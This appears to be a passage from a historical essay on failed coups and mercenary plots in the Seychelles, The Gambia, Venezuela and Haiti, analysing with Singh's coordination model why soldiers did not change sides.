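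Hoare, however, said that an NIS official named Claassen told him the cabinet had approved the plan in principle. This was hearsay, and Hoare's dates conflict. He said that he met NIS officials in Durban on 25 September, that the cabinet was due to consider the plan the following Tuesday, and that he met the brigadiers after it had approved. Yet he also said that his last contact with them, apart perhaps from a telephone call, was on 27 September, before that Tuesday.

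In its first report, the UN Security Council commission found it hard to believe that the South African authorities knew nothing, but it could not say how much they knew. By November 1982 it considered it clearly established that Defence Force personnel had supplied the weapons, that an army officer had joined the early discussions, and that the NIS had known of Hoare's plans from the start. It said that if ministers had been unaware, this showed "a remarkable lack of control" over their agencies. It also acknowledged that its evidence was limited, because the trial was about a hijacking and the defence minister, Magnus Malan, had prohibited testimony about certain army operations before 24 November 1981.

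South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission (TRC), which investigated apartheid-era abuses in the 1990s, went further, finding that senior NIS and military intelligence operatives had undertaken the operation with the collusion of elements in the Defence Force. It held Botha, Malan and the head of military intelligence, P. W. van der Westhuizen, accountable as heads of the institutions involved, but could not establish conclusively that Botha or any other minister had ordered the coup. The records of the State Security Council, the body of ministers and security chiefs that oversaw such matters, did not mention the operation until a week after it failed. Neither the commission nor reporters from the South African broadcaster SABC found any cabinet papers about the operation, according to *Special Report Transcripts for Section 5 of Episode 74*, from the SABC's series on the commission.

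Dolinschek told the TRC that Claassen had instructed him to ask Hoare for a plan, and that the cabinet had rejected Hoare's plan before approving an amended version. But as a prisoner in 1982 he had said that he did not report the plan to his superiors and merely assumed that they knew. He had reasons to shade the truth both times, because in 1982 he still hoped his government would help him, and by the time he spoke to the TRC he had worked for the African National Congress, that government's main opponent.

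Members of South Africa's intelligence services and army clearly helped Hoare, and ministers probably knew something about the plot. It is still unknown whether the cabinet approved it. The shortage of money suggests that South Africa's commitment was limited, since it was already paying for Denard's guard in the Comoros and could easily have afforded a yacht. It may have held back money to keep its role deniable, but the rifles it supplied were better evidence against it than cash would have been.

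### Two trials and a payment

In the Seychelles, the chief justice rejected the defence's argument that a foreigner could not commit treason there. Puren, Carey, England and Brooks pleaded guilty, and he sentenced them to death in July 1982. Dolinschek, who defended himself, received 20 years. The TRC reports that he too was first sentenced to death, but the UN commission, which had the trial transcript, gives 20 years, as does the SABC. Prosecutors dropped the treason charges against Sims and Ingle, but Sims went to prison for importing arms.

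South African prosecutors at first charged only five of the men who had flown to Durban and released the others. They later charged all 45 under the law on offences against civil aviation. The attorney general of Natal had considered charging them with conspiracy but decided he had no jurisdiction over a coup attempt abroad. Two of the men became state witnesses, leaving 43 on trial.

Accounts of the verdicts differ. According to the TRC, the court convicted only eight of the 43, because Malan's order had prevented 25 soldiers and reservists from testifying about military operations. The UN Security Council commission, summarising the judgment, reports that the court convicted 42: Hoare and Duffy on three counts, six men on two, and 34 on one. The court acquitted only Dukes, because his wounds had left him unable to take part in the hijacking.

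The figure of 42 convicted men is almost certainly right, since South Africa had sent the UN commission a copy of the judgment. The TRC's figure of eight probably refers to the men convicted on more than one count, though the TRC does not say so. Hoare received a 20-year sentence, with ten years suspended, and left prison under an amnesty in 1985. The 34 men convicted on a single count each received five years, with all but six months suspended.

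The prisoners in the Seychelles were also home within two years. Dolinschek told the SABC that during the army mutiny of August 1982 he broke out of his cell and helped the troops loyal to René, and that René then moved him and the other South Africans to an island as a reward. René pardoned the prisoners in 1983 after South Africa paid for their release.

The TRC puts South Africa's payment at $3 million. Pik Botha, the former foreign minister, confirmed the payment but remembered it as around 20 million rand, and Dolinschek said it was $22.5 million. The larger figures are close to the Seychelles government's estimate of the damage, $17.6 million, most of it from lost tourism. The two men may have been remembering what René asked for rather than what he got. Even $3 million was more than nine times what Hoare said the exiles had given him for the coup.

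## Counting on soldiers to change sides: The Gambia in 2014 and Venezuela in 2020

Exiles promised Mike Hoare a resistance force of 400 in the Seychelles, but nobody is known to have joined him. Two later attempts, in The Gambia and Venezuela, relied even more on inside help, but no military unit changed sides in either country. In December 2014 eight men attacked the Gambian president's official residence, expecting about 160 soldiers to join them. In May 2020 a force of about 60, mostly Venezuelan deserters, tried to return from Colombia by sea and overthrow a government with more than 100,000 troops.

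### How a soldier chooses a side

In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that a coup's outcome depends on what soldiers expect one another to do. Each wants to be on the winning side, and the side most soldiers join usually wins, a situation game theorists call a coordination game. Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and found that plotters tended to succeed when they could appear to be in control and certain to win. Appearances matter because, as The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* points out, people on the ground can hardly tell whether a coup in progress will succeed, and choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous.

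How confident a soldier must be before he joins a coup depends on what he stands to gain and lose. Suppose he gains b if he joins and the coup succeeds, loses c if he joins and it fails, and gets zero if he stays out. If he puts the chance of success at p, his expected gain from joining is pb − (1 − p)c, which is positive only when p is greater than c/(b + c). If b and c are equal, he needs better than even odds. But he may be risking a firing squad for a promotion. If c is nine times b, he has to be more than 90 per cent sure, so even a soldier who detests the president will stay in barracks if he gives the coup an 85 per cent chance.

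It is hard to be that sure of other people. Suppose a coup needs all 20 men of a platoon, and one of them thinks each of the other 19 is 99 per cent likely to join. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all 19 join is about 83 per cent. That is too low for him, so he stays out, and so does anyone else who reasons as he does. Real coups don't need every man, and soldiers' decisions are not independent. When a radio announcer declares that the government has fallen, every soldier hears it and knows that the others have heard it too. If they believe it, the same platoon may join the plotters together.

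Yahya Jammeh came to power in The Gambia in this way, as the journalist Stuart Reid recounts in the Pulitzer Center's *Gambia* (2016). One morning in 1994, junior officers angry about their pay seized the radio station, the airport and government buildings in Banjul, the capital. The president took refuge on a visiting American warship, and his guards left State House, the presidential residence, before the officers got there. By early evening the radio had announced that Jammeh, a 29-year-old lieutenant, was in charge. By some accounts the officers had begun planning only the night before.

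The calculation is too simple in several ways. A soldier may be able to wait until the result is clear and then join the winners. If latecomers still get half the reward, the confidence he needs to join early rises from 90 to about 95 per cent. But a sentry under attack can't really stay out, because his own side may punish him for failing to shoot. Some soldiers will fight for a ruler out of loyalty, whatever they think of his chances. A colonel who changes sides may also take hundreds of men with him, whether or not they expect the coup to succeed.

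Singh's theory also comes from coups by soldiers. Mitchell Sutton notes in his *Australian Outlook* review of the book that its case studies rest mainly on research in Ghana, including interviews with people who took part in coups there. Officers who start a coup already have some troops with them, which gives other soldiers a reason to take them seriously, while a dozen men who have just crossed the border have to persuade soldiers to do so without that support.

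### The Gambian plotters

The Gambia is a strip of land along the Gambia River, with fewer than two million people, and is surrounded by Senegal except on the coast. Jammeh had taken power easily, and he made it hard for anyone else to do the same. He set up a National Intelligence Agency and a network of informers. The State Guards, who protected State House and the only road bridge out of the capital, came largely from his own ethnic group, the Jola. Soldiers still tried to overthrow him several times.

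Jammeh gave Lamin Sanneh command of the State Guards in July 2012. Sanneh had trained at Sandhurst in Britain and at the National Defense University in Washington. According to Reid, he lost the post in February 2013 after refusing an order to dismiss subordinates without cause. He fled with his family, settled near Baltimore as a refugee and found work teaching information technology at $28 an hour.

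Sanneh then began recruiting other Gambians abroad. Banka Manneh, an activist in the state of Georgia, helped plan the new government. Njaga Jagne and Alagie Barrow had been officers in the US National Guard. Papa Faal, who had served in the US Air Force and Army, was a great-nephew of the president Jammeh had overthrown. At 13, he was held hostage during a 1981 coup attempt that Senegalese troops put down. He wrote in a 2013 memoir that coups lead to further coups.

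Most of the budget of about $221,000 came from Cherno Njie, a property developer in Texas who was to lead the country for a transitional period. *United States of America v. Cherno Njie and Papa Faal*, a sworn statement by the FBI agent Nicholas Marshall in support of the first criminal charges, recounts what Faal told investigators. Faal understood that each man had received $4,000 to cover his bills at home while he was away. He said he had joined because Jammeh was "rigging elections" and because of the "plight of the Gambian people".

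These men were unpaid volunteers rather than mercenaries. Njie stood to gain the presidency and Sanneh had a personal grievance, but the others risked comfortable lives for very little personal reward. Using volunteers kept the plot's cost below what Hoare had spent in 1981, even before adjusting for inflation. A good cause did not necessarily make the plotters more convincing to soldiers in Banjul, who needed to know whether they would win.

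### The plan and the 160 soldiers

The group discussed the operation in conference calls every other Saturday and kept the plan in a shared online document, which listed eight assumptions. According to Reid, two of them were that the local partners would not leak and that the security forces would not resist. The plotters preferred to ambush Jammeh's motorcade and take him prisoner, but they were prepared to kill him. Attacking State House was the last and most dangerous option.

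Every version of the plan depended on 160 Gambian soldiers joining the coup. Sanneh told the others that he could bring them in because he had been a popular instructor and had taught hundreds of men. Once the plotters had taken State House, Njie was to persuade the army commander to accept the change. The army would then secure the airport, ports and border posts, and the new government would announce itself on state radio and television.

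The attackers needed soldiers' help to take the building, but the announcement that might have persuaded other soldiers to join would come only afterward. Until then, anyone who had privately promised to help had only Sanneh's word that others had promised too. Sanneh could not let them all meet, because one informer would have exposed everyone.

Gambian soldiers had good reason to fear informers. Gambia's truth commission, in a report published by the Ministry of Justice, described an earlier plot by two exiles, Saul Ndow and Mahawa Cham. The men helping them buy weapons were working for Jammeh's government. They led the exiles into a trap in southern Senegal, and members of Jammeh's hit squad, the Junglers, killed both. A soldier who heard from Sanneh had to consider whether the coup would work and whether the offer was a test of his loyalty.

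The plotters had much less trouble getting weapons than men. They bought rifles from American gun dealers and shipped them to Banjul by sea. In a statement reproduced in The Standard's *Government clears air on 'terrorist' attack*, the Gambian government said it had recovered 35 firearms, including heavy and light machine guns. That is more than four for each attacker.

### A week of cancelled attacks

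Sanneh had hoped for about 20 fighters from abroad. One recruit dropped out after his mother confiscated his passport, and another American veteran withdrew. Manneh quarrelled with the group over the transition plan and was no longer included in the calls. In Dakar, the Senegalese capital, Sanneh assembled five former Gambian soldiers who had fallen out with Jammeh. By late December, 11 men were living in three safe houses in The Gambia.

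The plotters expected Jammeh to drive out of the capital at Christmas, but he stayed indoors. A source among the president's bodyguards then told Sanneh that Jammeh would leave for a trip abroad before dawn on 27 December. The men were getting ready to ambush him when they learned that he had put off his departure until 10 a.m., when crowds would be along the road. Sanneh called off the attack.

With Jammeh gone, they decided to kidnap General Saul Badjie, his closest military adviser. Three of them found Badjie outside a supermarket, but one was inside shopping, and the general drove away before he got back. On the night of 28 December they waited for an army captain who had agreed to help them take State House, but he did not answer Sanneh's calls. Some of the men began to doubt that Sanneh had the support he claimed.

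On 29 December Sanneh proposed attacking State House that night with the men they had. Mustapha Faal, a former captain who was not related to Papa Faal, said he had not come to commit suicide and was leaving. Sanneh asked him not to tell the others, because they would leave too. Like the soldiers they hoped to recruit, each plotter was willing to take part only while he believed the others would.

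Sanneh argued that every extra day increased the risk of discovery and that calling off the attack would abandon the soldiers who had agreed to help. Njie, who disliked living among so many weapons, also wanted to go ahead. These were reasons to act quickly, but they did not make the attack more likely to work. The captain had already failed to appear, which was the best evidence the group had about what its other contacts would do.

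### The attack on State House

Eight men met in a graveyard near State House at about 1 a.m. on 30 December. One was a serving soldier whom Sanneh had recruited at the last minute. Sanneh told them that Badjie was not in the building after all, but that soldiers were standing by inside and near the airport. So neither the president nor his chief adviser was there to be captured. Even if the attackers had taken the building, Jammeh could still have given orders by telephone.

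Sanneh led four men to the front gate at about 2 a.m., while three others drove to the back. The front party disarmed two sentries without firing a shot, and one man, Modou Njie (no relation to Cherno Njie), drove their car through a series of barriers. Then a guard in a tower opened fire. Bai Lowe, a former member of the Junglers, knew the guard and climbed up to talk to him, but the guard fired again. Soon afterwards a shot killed Sanneh.

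Lowe tried to drag Sanneh's body away, partly to get the phone that held Sanneh's messages to the contacts inside, but he had to leave the body behind. The surviving attackers then had no way to reach any soldiers who might have been waiting for a signal.

Guards at the back gate fired on the second car before it had stopped. Alagie Nyass, a former gendarme, tried to drive through the gate, and the guards killed him as he got out. Papa Faal and Musa Sarr radioed the other team, got no answer and fled. Jagne died during the fighting at the front. Modou Njie reached the office of the State Guards' commander, where everyone seemed confused, and the guards captured him.

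When Lowe telephoned Modou Njie, the commander answered. Lowe told him that rebel reinforcements had arrived outside and would slaughter anyone who came out. The commander believed him long enough for Lowe to escape. The attackers were already running away by then, and it was the only time that night that they appeared stronger than they were.

Early accounts disagree about who died. According to Marshall's statement, Faal believed that everyone in the front party had died. The Gambian government announced four deaths but listed Dawda Bojang both among the dead and among four men who had escaped or left the group. Reid found that Bojang had waited at a safe house and returned to Germany. The true number is almost certainly three. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four United States Citizens Sentenced for Attempting to Overthrow the Gambian Government* gives that figure, and the journalist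 Lamin Cham later reported that police had exhumed three bodies, believed to be those of Sanneh, Jagne and Nyass, from an unmarked grave.

### Whether the guards knew

American officials had been watching Sanneh. FBI agents visited him in early December because he had bought a ticket to West Africa, and he told them he was going to see his family. The FBI also called Barrow, who was already in Dakar, to ask where he was. A *Washington Post* investigation, republished by The Fatu Network as *How a reviled African ruler survived a coup*, reported in May 2015 that the State Department had then warned a country near The Gambia, hoping it would stop Sanneh. Adam Goldman, one of the reporters, explained in NPR's *Latest Attempted Coup in Gambia Began on US Soil* (2015) that the FBI did not have enough evidence to arrest Sanneh, and that officials feared that if they warned Jammeh directly, he would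 round up innocent Americans.

The country was probably Senegal, though two Senegalese officials told Reid that their government would never have tipped off Jammeh. Somebody may have done so anyway, since one of Sanneh's contacts reported that a person at State House had received a text message from a Senegalese number saying that plotters were in the country. The contact said nobody was taking it seriously. Rumours were also going round among Gambians abroad, and two weeks before the attack a radio host in North Carolina told his Facebook followers that something big was coming.

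Papa Faal thought there were more guards than usual in the tower that fired on him. According to the Justice Department's summary of the guilty pleas and court papers, the attackers found extra soldiers at State House. An American official told the *Washington Post* that the Gambians had been waiting for them.

Lowe disagreed, saying that everyone he met at State House seemed surprised, and that a government expecting an attack would hardly have let armed men through the checkpoint on the bridge or left two sentries to be disarmed. The confusion in the commander's office supports his account. Most likely a vague warning had reached State House and prompted some extra guards, but nobody had planned an ambush, since Jammeh's security services would surely have preferred to raid the safe houses.

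Eight men attacked a fortified compound assuming its guards would run away, but some of the guards fired instead. That is enough to explain the failure, whether or not there was a leak. Manneh thought Sanneh had persuaded himself that soldiers were so tired of Jammeh that they would join any attack once it started.

### Reprisals and sentences

The Gambian government arrested relatives and friends of the attackers, including Sanneh's elderly mother and Lowe's 16-year-old son. Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch said that most of the detainees were believed to be at the intelligence agency's headquarters, cut off from the outside world. Jammeh released the relatives in July 2015, along with many other prisoners. *Compendium Part A* (2022), by the country's truth commission (TRRC), lists the detention of the attackers' families among the agency's unlawful acts.

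A soldier considering a coup therefore had to think of his family as well as himself, which meant Jammeh had made c very large in the calculation.

A court martial tried six soldiers in secret and, according to Amnesty International's *Gambia soldiers sentenced to death in secret trial must not be executed* (2015), sentenced three to death and three to life imprisonment. The Point's *Six military officers sentenced for Dec 30 State House attack* (2015) reports an army statement that the sentences ranged from ten years to death. Reid identifies the six as Modou Njie, four insiders whom Sanneh had been courting, and a soldier accused of cowardice in front of the enemy. A secret trial under Jammeh is poor evidence of guilt. But if the court was right about the four insiders, Sanneh had real contacts, including a lieutenant-colonel and three captains or lieutenants, and none of them acted when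 the shooting started.

In the United States, Cherno Njie, Barrow, Manneh and Faal pleaded guilty to weapons offences and to conspiring to violate the Neutrality Act, a 1794 law against private military expeditions. In May 2016 a federal judge sentenced Njie to a year and a day in prison, and Barrow and Manneh to six months each. Faal, who had told the FBI everything, received no further time. Prosecutors had asked for 63 months for Njie and Manneh and 41 for Barrow, according to WORLD's *Four Americans sentenced for failed Gambian coup*.

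According to the Star Tribune's *3 men get prison for failed Gambia coup*, Njie told the court that he agreed to support the coup only after Sanneh told him that an American military attaché in Senegal had said Washington was behind it. Sanneh was dead and could not confirm this. American involvement is hard to reconcile with the FBI's visits or the State Department's attempt to have Sanneh stopped. Njie may well have believed in it, though, since Sanneh had also told the group about soldiers who never came.

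### Venezuela: Silvercorp and the disputed contract

The men behind the Venezuelan attempt also hoped that a small attack would start a larger revolt. In January 2019 Juan Guaidó, the head of Venezuela's parliament, declared himself interim president in place of Nicolás Maduro, and the United States and dozens of other countries recognised him. On 30 April he appeared outside an air base in Caracas with a few soldiers and called on the armed forces to rise, but very few did. Hundreds of soldiers had already deserted to Colombia that year, and many were living there with little money and no clear future.

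Jordan Goudreau, a Canadian-born veteran of the US Army's Special Forces, ran a small security company in Florida called Silvercorp USA. In 2019 he met Clíver Alcalá, a retired Venezuelan general living in Colombia who was organising some of the deserters. Goudreau also negotiated with members of a strategy committee that Guaidó had set up.

In October 2019 two of Guaidó's representatives, J. J. Rendón and Sergio Vergara, signed an agreement with Silvercorp for an operation to capture Maduro and remove his government, priced at about $213 million. Goudreau later produced a copy that also appeared to carry Guaidó's signature, but Guaidó denied signing it. Rendón acknowledged signing it and paying Goudreau $50,000 for expenses, but said the agreement was exploratory and never took effect because Goudreau could not show that he had the men or the financing. Goudreau maintained that it was binding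 and that the opposition had failed to pay. The Daily Muck reported in *Former Army Green Beret Who Organized Failed Coup in Venezuela Charged* that it could not verify the contract's authenticity.

The argument over the signature matters for Guaidó's responsibility, but much less for the raid itself. Both sides agree that Goudreau never received the main payment. Rendón said the committee broke with Goudreau in November 2019, so when the boats left six months later, Goudreau had neither the money nor the political backing described in the agreement.

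Goudreau went ahead anyway. Prosecutors allege that from November 2019 he and a Venezuelan associate, Yacsy Alvarez, conspired to export weapons illegally from the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Green Beret and Venezuelan National Charged with Violating Export and Firearms*. *US arrests a former Green Beret over the failed 2020 raid*, an Associated Press story carried by MCAC, adds that the shipments to Colombia allegedly included rifles, silencers and night-vision goggles.

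### The camps and the leak

The deserters trained in houses around Riohacha, on Colombia's Caribbean coast near the Venezuelan border. Ephraim Mattos, a former US Navy SEAL who taught some of them first aid, told the Associated Press that they slept on floors, skipped meals and practised with broomsticks instead of rifles. The original plan was for about 300 men to enter Venezuela, attack military bases and set off a popular revolt. By the spring of 2020, far fewer were available.

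Maduro's government had informers among them. In March Colombian police seized a load of rifles on its way to the camps, and Alcalá said publicly that the weapons were his. At about the same time, the United States charged him and Maduro with drug trafficking, and he then surrendered to the American authorities. Within days Diosdado Cabello, one of the most powerful figures in Maduro's party, described the camps and named Goudreau on state television. On 1 May, two days before the first landing, the Associated Press published a long account of the scheme.

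The government could have caught the raiders without revealing that it knew of the plot. By announcing what it knew, Cabello also told every Venezuelan officer that the government was ready and that the other officers knew this too. Anyone who had been thinking of helping the raiders would now expect to act alone.

### The boats

The first boat reached the coast near Macuto, north of Caracas, in the early hours of 3 May. Venezuelan forces were waiting and killed eight men, according to the government. The second boat got only as far as the fishing village of Chuao, where police and local people captured its occupants on 4 May. Two were Americans, Luke Denman and Airan Berry, who had served with Goudreau in the Special Forces. Denman said on state television that his task was to secure an airport so that the group could fly Maduro to the United States. He said this as a prisoner, but the aim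 fits the wording of the Silvercorp agreement.

Goudreau was not on either boat. On 3 May he appeared in a video with Javier Nieto Quintero, a former captain in Venezuela's National Guard, and announced a "daring amphibious raid" into the heart of Caracas. He said that his men were still fighting and that units had gone into action in the south, west and east of the country.

The video was meant to persuade soldiers that the coup was already winning, which is what Singh says successful plotters do. It failed because anyone in Venezuela could see that there was no fighting in Caracas, and the government was soon broadcasting pictures of its prisoners. Plotters who hold a radio station can at least keep the government's denial off the air for a few hours, but Goudreau had only the internet and could not stop the government's broadcasts.

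A Venezuelan court sentenced Denman and Berry to 20 years each in August 2020. They went home in December 2023 as part of a prisoner exchange with the United States.

### The case against Goudreau

American police arrested Goudreau in New York in July 2024. He faced 14 counts, including smuggling and unlawful possession of machine guns, and pleaded not guilty. Investigators said in court papers that they had found his DNA on some of about 60 automatic weapons, according to ABC News' *DNA on weapons implicates ex-U.S. Green Beret in attempted Venezuelan coup*.

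Goudreau's defence was that he thought the US government supported him. According to ABC News' *Ex-Green Beret behind failed Venezuela raid released pending trial on weapons charges*, there is no evidence that American officials approved either the raid or the weapons exports, though President Trump had made clear that he wanted Maduro gone. The prosecutor asked why a man who believed he had official approval would have searched the internet for advice on fleeing the law. Less than two months before the raid, the United States had announced a $15 million reward for information leading to Maduro's arrest, which may have encouraged Goudreau to think he would be forgiven if he succeeded.

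A judge released Goudreau on a $2 million bond, secured by an apartment belonging to the filmmaker Jen Gatien. In 2025 prosecutors asked the court to jail him again because he had allegedly threatened her, Newsday reported. He failed to appear at the hearing on 31 October, according to the FBI notice reproduced in OpenSanctions' *Jordan Guy MacDonald Goudreau*. Cohen (2026) reported in *US veteran flees ahead of US trial over failed 2020 Maduro ouster* that prosecutors declared him a fugitive in March 2026 and asked the judge to order the bond forfeited. "We do not know where he is," his lawyer said. His trial had been due to start in June.

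### How the United States captured Maduro

By then the US government had done what Goudreau promised. On 3 January 2026 American special forces seized Maduro at his home in Caracas and took him to New York, where he pleaded not guilty to drug-trafficking charges. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said more than 150 aircraft had taken part. They struck Venezuelan air defences and covered the helicopters carrying the assault force.

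The assault force could rely on that support regardless of what most Venezuelan soldiers did. It needed to hold Maduro's residence only long enough to remove him, and it had a way out. Goudreau's men had no aircraft, no reserves and no way to leave Caracas if they reached it, so they needed Venezuelan units to join them almost at once.

The American raid was not a coup in the sense used here, because Maduro's vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president, and the same armed forces and most of the same officials stayed in place. Enough force can remove a president without any defections, but it does not by itself give anyone else control of the government.

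### Why the soldiers stayed put

Soldiers may stay out of a coup because they support the government or because they expect the coup to fail. They behave the same way in both cases, so it is hard to tell how far the coordination model explains these failures.

Venezuela's senior officers had much to lose under a new government. Many held ministries or profitable posts in state companies, and some faced criminal charges abroad. For them b may have been negative, in which case no degree of confidence in the plotters' victory would have persuaded them to change sides. Junior soldiers were poorer and had more reason to want change, but the boldest of them, who were the most likely to start a mutiny from inside, had already left for Colombia. Those who stayed had seen Guaidó's appeal fail in April 2019, when he had American support and the world's attention, and had no reason to expect a few dozen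 men in boats to do better.

In The Gambia, the evidence points more clearly to soldiers' expectations. Sanneh's contacts seem to have been real, and his view that many soldiers disliked Jammeh was reasonable. But he asked them to risk their lives for his force in the middle of the night, when they had no sign that others were moving. The force could not get past the guard towers, and soldiers who waited an hour learned that Sanneh was dead.

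Jammeh lost the presidential election of December 2016 and refused to leave office. When troops from neighbouring countries gathered the next month to enforce the result, the head of the Gambian army said his men would not fight them. Many of these soldiers had been in the army two years earlier, when nobody came to help Sanneh, but now they could see that Jammeh was going to lose.

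## Killing a president without taking power: Haiti in 2021

In the early hours of 7 July 2021, about two dozen hired men entered the home of Haiti's president, Jovenel Moïse, in the hills above Port-au-Prince, and killed him in his bedroom. They got further than the plotters in The Gambia and Venezuela, who never came near the presidents they meant to remove. But within days most of the attackers were dead or in custody, and the judge they expected to succeed Moïse never took office.

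Most of what is known comes from prosecutions in Miami, where the plotters found their money and made many of their plans. Several of the main witnesses had pleaded guilty and hoped for shorter sentences, so their accounts of who knew what may be unreliable.

### A security firm's investment

According to the US Department of Justice's *Four Florida Men Arrested in Plot to Kill Haitian President*, the deal dates from a meeting in South Florida in April 2021. Arcángel Pretel Ortiz, a Colombian, and Antonio Intriago, a Venezuelan-American, ran two security companies known together as CTU. They agreed to help replace Moïse with Christian Sanon, a Haitian-American pastor and doctor. Once in office, Sanon would give CTU contracts for infrastructure, security forces and military equipment.

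Walter Veintemilla, a mortgage broker, provided $175,000 in credit. Prosecutors traced the money to US government loans meant to help businesses through the COVID-19 pandemic. The sum was less than the Gambian exiles had raised for a smaller force. Like Mike Hoare's backers in the Seychelles, the investors were counting on the next government to make the venture profitable.

Pretel Ortiz was also an FBI informant. The Miami Herald reported that an FBI agent testified he had attended a meeting at CTU with Pretel Ortiz and Sanon three months before the killing, but had not known of any plot. The agent's presence does not show that the FBI approved of anything, but it may have helped Pretel Ortiz, who wore fake US military-style uniforms and called himself "Colonel Gabriel", pass for a man with official backing.

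### What the Colombians knew

CTU recruited 22 former Colombian soldiers. Colombia's long war against guerrillas produced many experienced soldiers, who often retire in their forties on modest pensions. The United Arab Emirates began hiring them around 2010 and later sent some to Yemen, so an offer of security work abroad was not unusual. Others have since fought for pay in Ukraine and Sudan. The wife of one recruit told Colombian radio that the job in Haiti paid $2,700 a month, which is less than Simon Mann's men were to earn in 2004, even without adjusting for inflation.

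CTU hired the men as bodyguards for Sanon. One of them, Mario Palacios, told the FBI that he had gone to Haiti to provide security and only later heard about an operation to arrest the president, according to The Gleaner (2022). The Colombian government said that most of the men had been deceived and that only a few knew the mission was criminal, WRVO (2022) reported.

On 6 July the group gathered at a house near the president's home to collect weapons. James Solages, CTU's representative in Haiti, announced there that the mission was to kill Moïse, according to the US Department of Justice's *Additional Four Charged in Connection with Plot to Kill Haitian President*. The Miami Herald reported that Palacios and Rodolphe Jaar, a Haitian businessman who helped obtain weapons, both testified that they had learned this at the last minute. Both had reason to say they learned as late as possible.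 But Palacios admitted when he pleaded guilty that he had known before the attack began that the president would die, according to JURIST's *Colombia national pleads guilty over role in assassination of Haitian president* (2023).

It is quite possible that the leaders knew of the plan to kill the president for weeks, the men assigned to the bedroom for hours, and some of those outside not at all. Keeping recruits ignorant also protected the plot from leaks. But men who thought they were serving a lawful warrant would have had no reason to prepare for a fight with the police afterwards.

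### From kidnapping to killing

The plotters at first planned to take Moïse alive. In late May and early June, according to the US Department of Justice's *Four Defendants Convicted in Plot to Kill Haitian President Jovenel Moïse*, they discussed seizing him at his sister's house, drugging him and forcing him to resign. They then planned to seize him on 19 June, when he returned from a trip abroad, and fly him out of the country. They could not get the aircraft or weapons they needed. Many of these schemes depended on Haitian gangs.

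The plotters also changed their candidate for president. By June they had realised that Sanon, a pastor from Florida, was constitutionally unqualified and had little popular support, so they turned to Windelle Coq Thélot, a Supreme Court judge whom Moïse had removed that February. Her claim was somewhat better than Sanon's because Haiti's 1987 constitution, before its later amendment, passed a vacant presidency to the court's senior judge.

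Coq Thélot signed a request for help in arresting Moïse. A second document, supposedly also signed by her, promised immunity to those who took part. The Miami Herald reported that an Ecuadorian lawyer told the jury he had drafted an arrest warrant for the president and immunity papers for CTU's owners.

After the failure of 19 June a new figure appeared, Joseph Badio, an official in the government's anti-corruption unit who lost his job weeks before the killing. Germán Rivera, the retired army captain who led the Colombians, testified that Pretel Ortiz told him to follow Badio's instructions, that Badio was to give the signal for the attack, and that Badio was the source for the layout of the house, the Miami Herald reported. Prosecutors date the turn towards assassination to the same weeks.

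Killing Moïse was simpler than kidnapping him, since it required neither an aircraft nor a place to hold him. But it made taking power harder. A captive president could have signed a resignation, which would have given his successor at least a formal claim to the office. After a murder, the police had good reason to hunt the killers.

### The raid and the guards

The attackers arrived at about 1 a.m. Someone in the dark announced a US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) operation and told everyone to stand down, according to The Haitian Times' *After Midnight in Pèlerin* (2026). The DEA denied any involvement. Moïse's wife, Martine, told the jury that when the gunfire woke her, her husband said, "Honey, we are dead," according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *4 people convicted of conspiracy in US trial tied to 2021 assassination* (2026). A five-man group called the Delta Team had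 the task of reaching the bedroom. Moïse suffered 12 gunshot wounds. Martine was badly wounded and survived by pretending to be dead.

The guards' failure to protect the president remains largely unexplained. Martine Moïse said in an interview that month that 30 to 50 men usually guarded the house, and that her husband had phoned his security chiefs for help. None of the guards is known to have been hurt. In The Gambia, a few men in guard towers had stopped an attack by firing on the attackers. Moïse's guards may have believed the DEA story, taken bribes or followed orders. The DEA story could explain some hesitation at the gate, but it hardly explains why no effective help came, so an insider had probably arranged for the guards to stand aside. Haitian police arrested several security officials, but no court has tried them. One of them, the palace security chief Dimitri Hérard, escaped during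 a mass prison break in early 2024.

Lawyers for the Florida defendants argued that Badio and several police officers had killed Moïse before the Colombians arrived. The Miami Herald reported that one of the Colombians also accused a presidential security chief of killing a comrade named Capador with a shot to the head. But bullets from both Moïse and his wife, Martine, matched a rifle that the Delta Team had carried, and her testimony contradicted the defence's version. The jury rejected that version, though officials may still have helped the attackers get in.

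### Three claimants, none of them the plotters' choice

After the killing, Intriago texted the national police chief, Léon Charles, that the men had acted on a judge's order and that Charles "must stop any confrontation" with them. He also offered Charles a job at his firm and international protection for Charles's family, according to the Miami Herald.

The police surrounded the Colombians instead. The Miami Herald reported that three died and The Haitian Times reported two, but three is more likely. Of the 22 men, Palacios escaped to Jamaica, Rivera went into American custody in January 2023, and 17 were still in Haitian prisons in 2026.

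Claude Joseph, the interim prime minister, announced the president's death and declared a 15-day state of siege. His position was doubtful because Moïse had named Ariel Henry to replace him two days before the killing, though Henry had not yet taken the oath. The head of the Supreme Court had died of COVID-19 in June. The lack of elections had left Parliament with only ten senators, eight of whom chose the Senate's president, Joseph Lambert, as provisional head of state.

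The police obeyed Joseph at first. On 17 July the Core Group, made up of the ambassadors of the United States, France and other influential countries and representatives of the UN and regional bodies, urged Henry to form a government. Joseph gave way, and Henry took office on 20 July. Henry never held an election, and gangs forced him out in 2024.

All three claimants held a public office or had just been appointed to one. Coq Thélot, by contrast, had lost her office, and no ministry, police unit or foreign government backed her.

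A few men, or perhaps a drone, can remove a leader in minutes, but replacing him requires thousands of officials and police to settle on one person. Soldiers face the same coordination problem in a coup. An existing office or a public endorsement by powerful foreign governments helps a claimant because everyone knows about it. Coq Thélot's candidacy had to stay secret to protect the plot, so hardly anyone could have expected to obey her. Bob Denard had avoided this difficulty in 1978 by bringing back a former president.

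### The cases in Miami and Port-au-Prince

In 2023 and 2024 a US judge sentenced five men to life in prison: Jaar, Rivera, Palacios, the former Haitian senator John Joël Joseph and the Haitian-American Joseph Vincent. A sixth, Frederick Bergmann, received nine years, LatinNews reports. The former senator told the court he had meant to stop Moïse, not kill him, according to Le Nouvelliste's *Assassinat du président Jovenel Moïse*.

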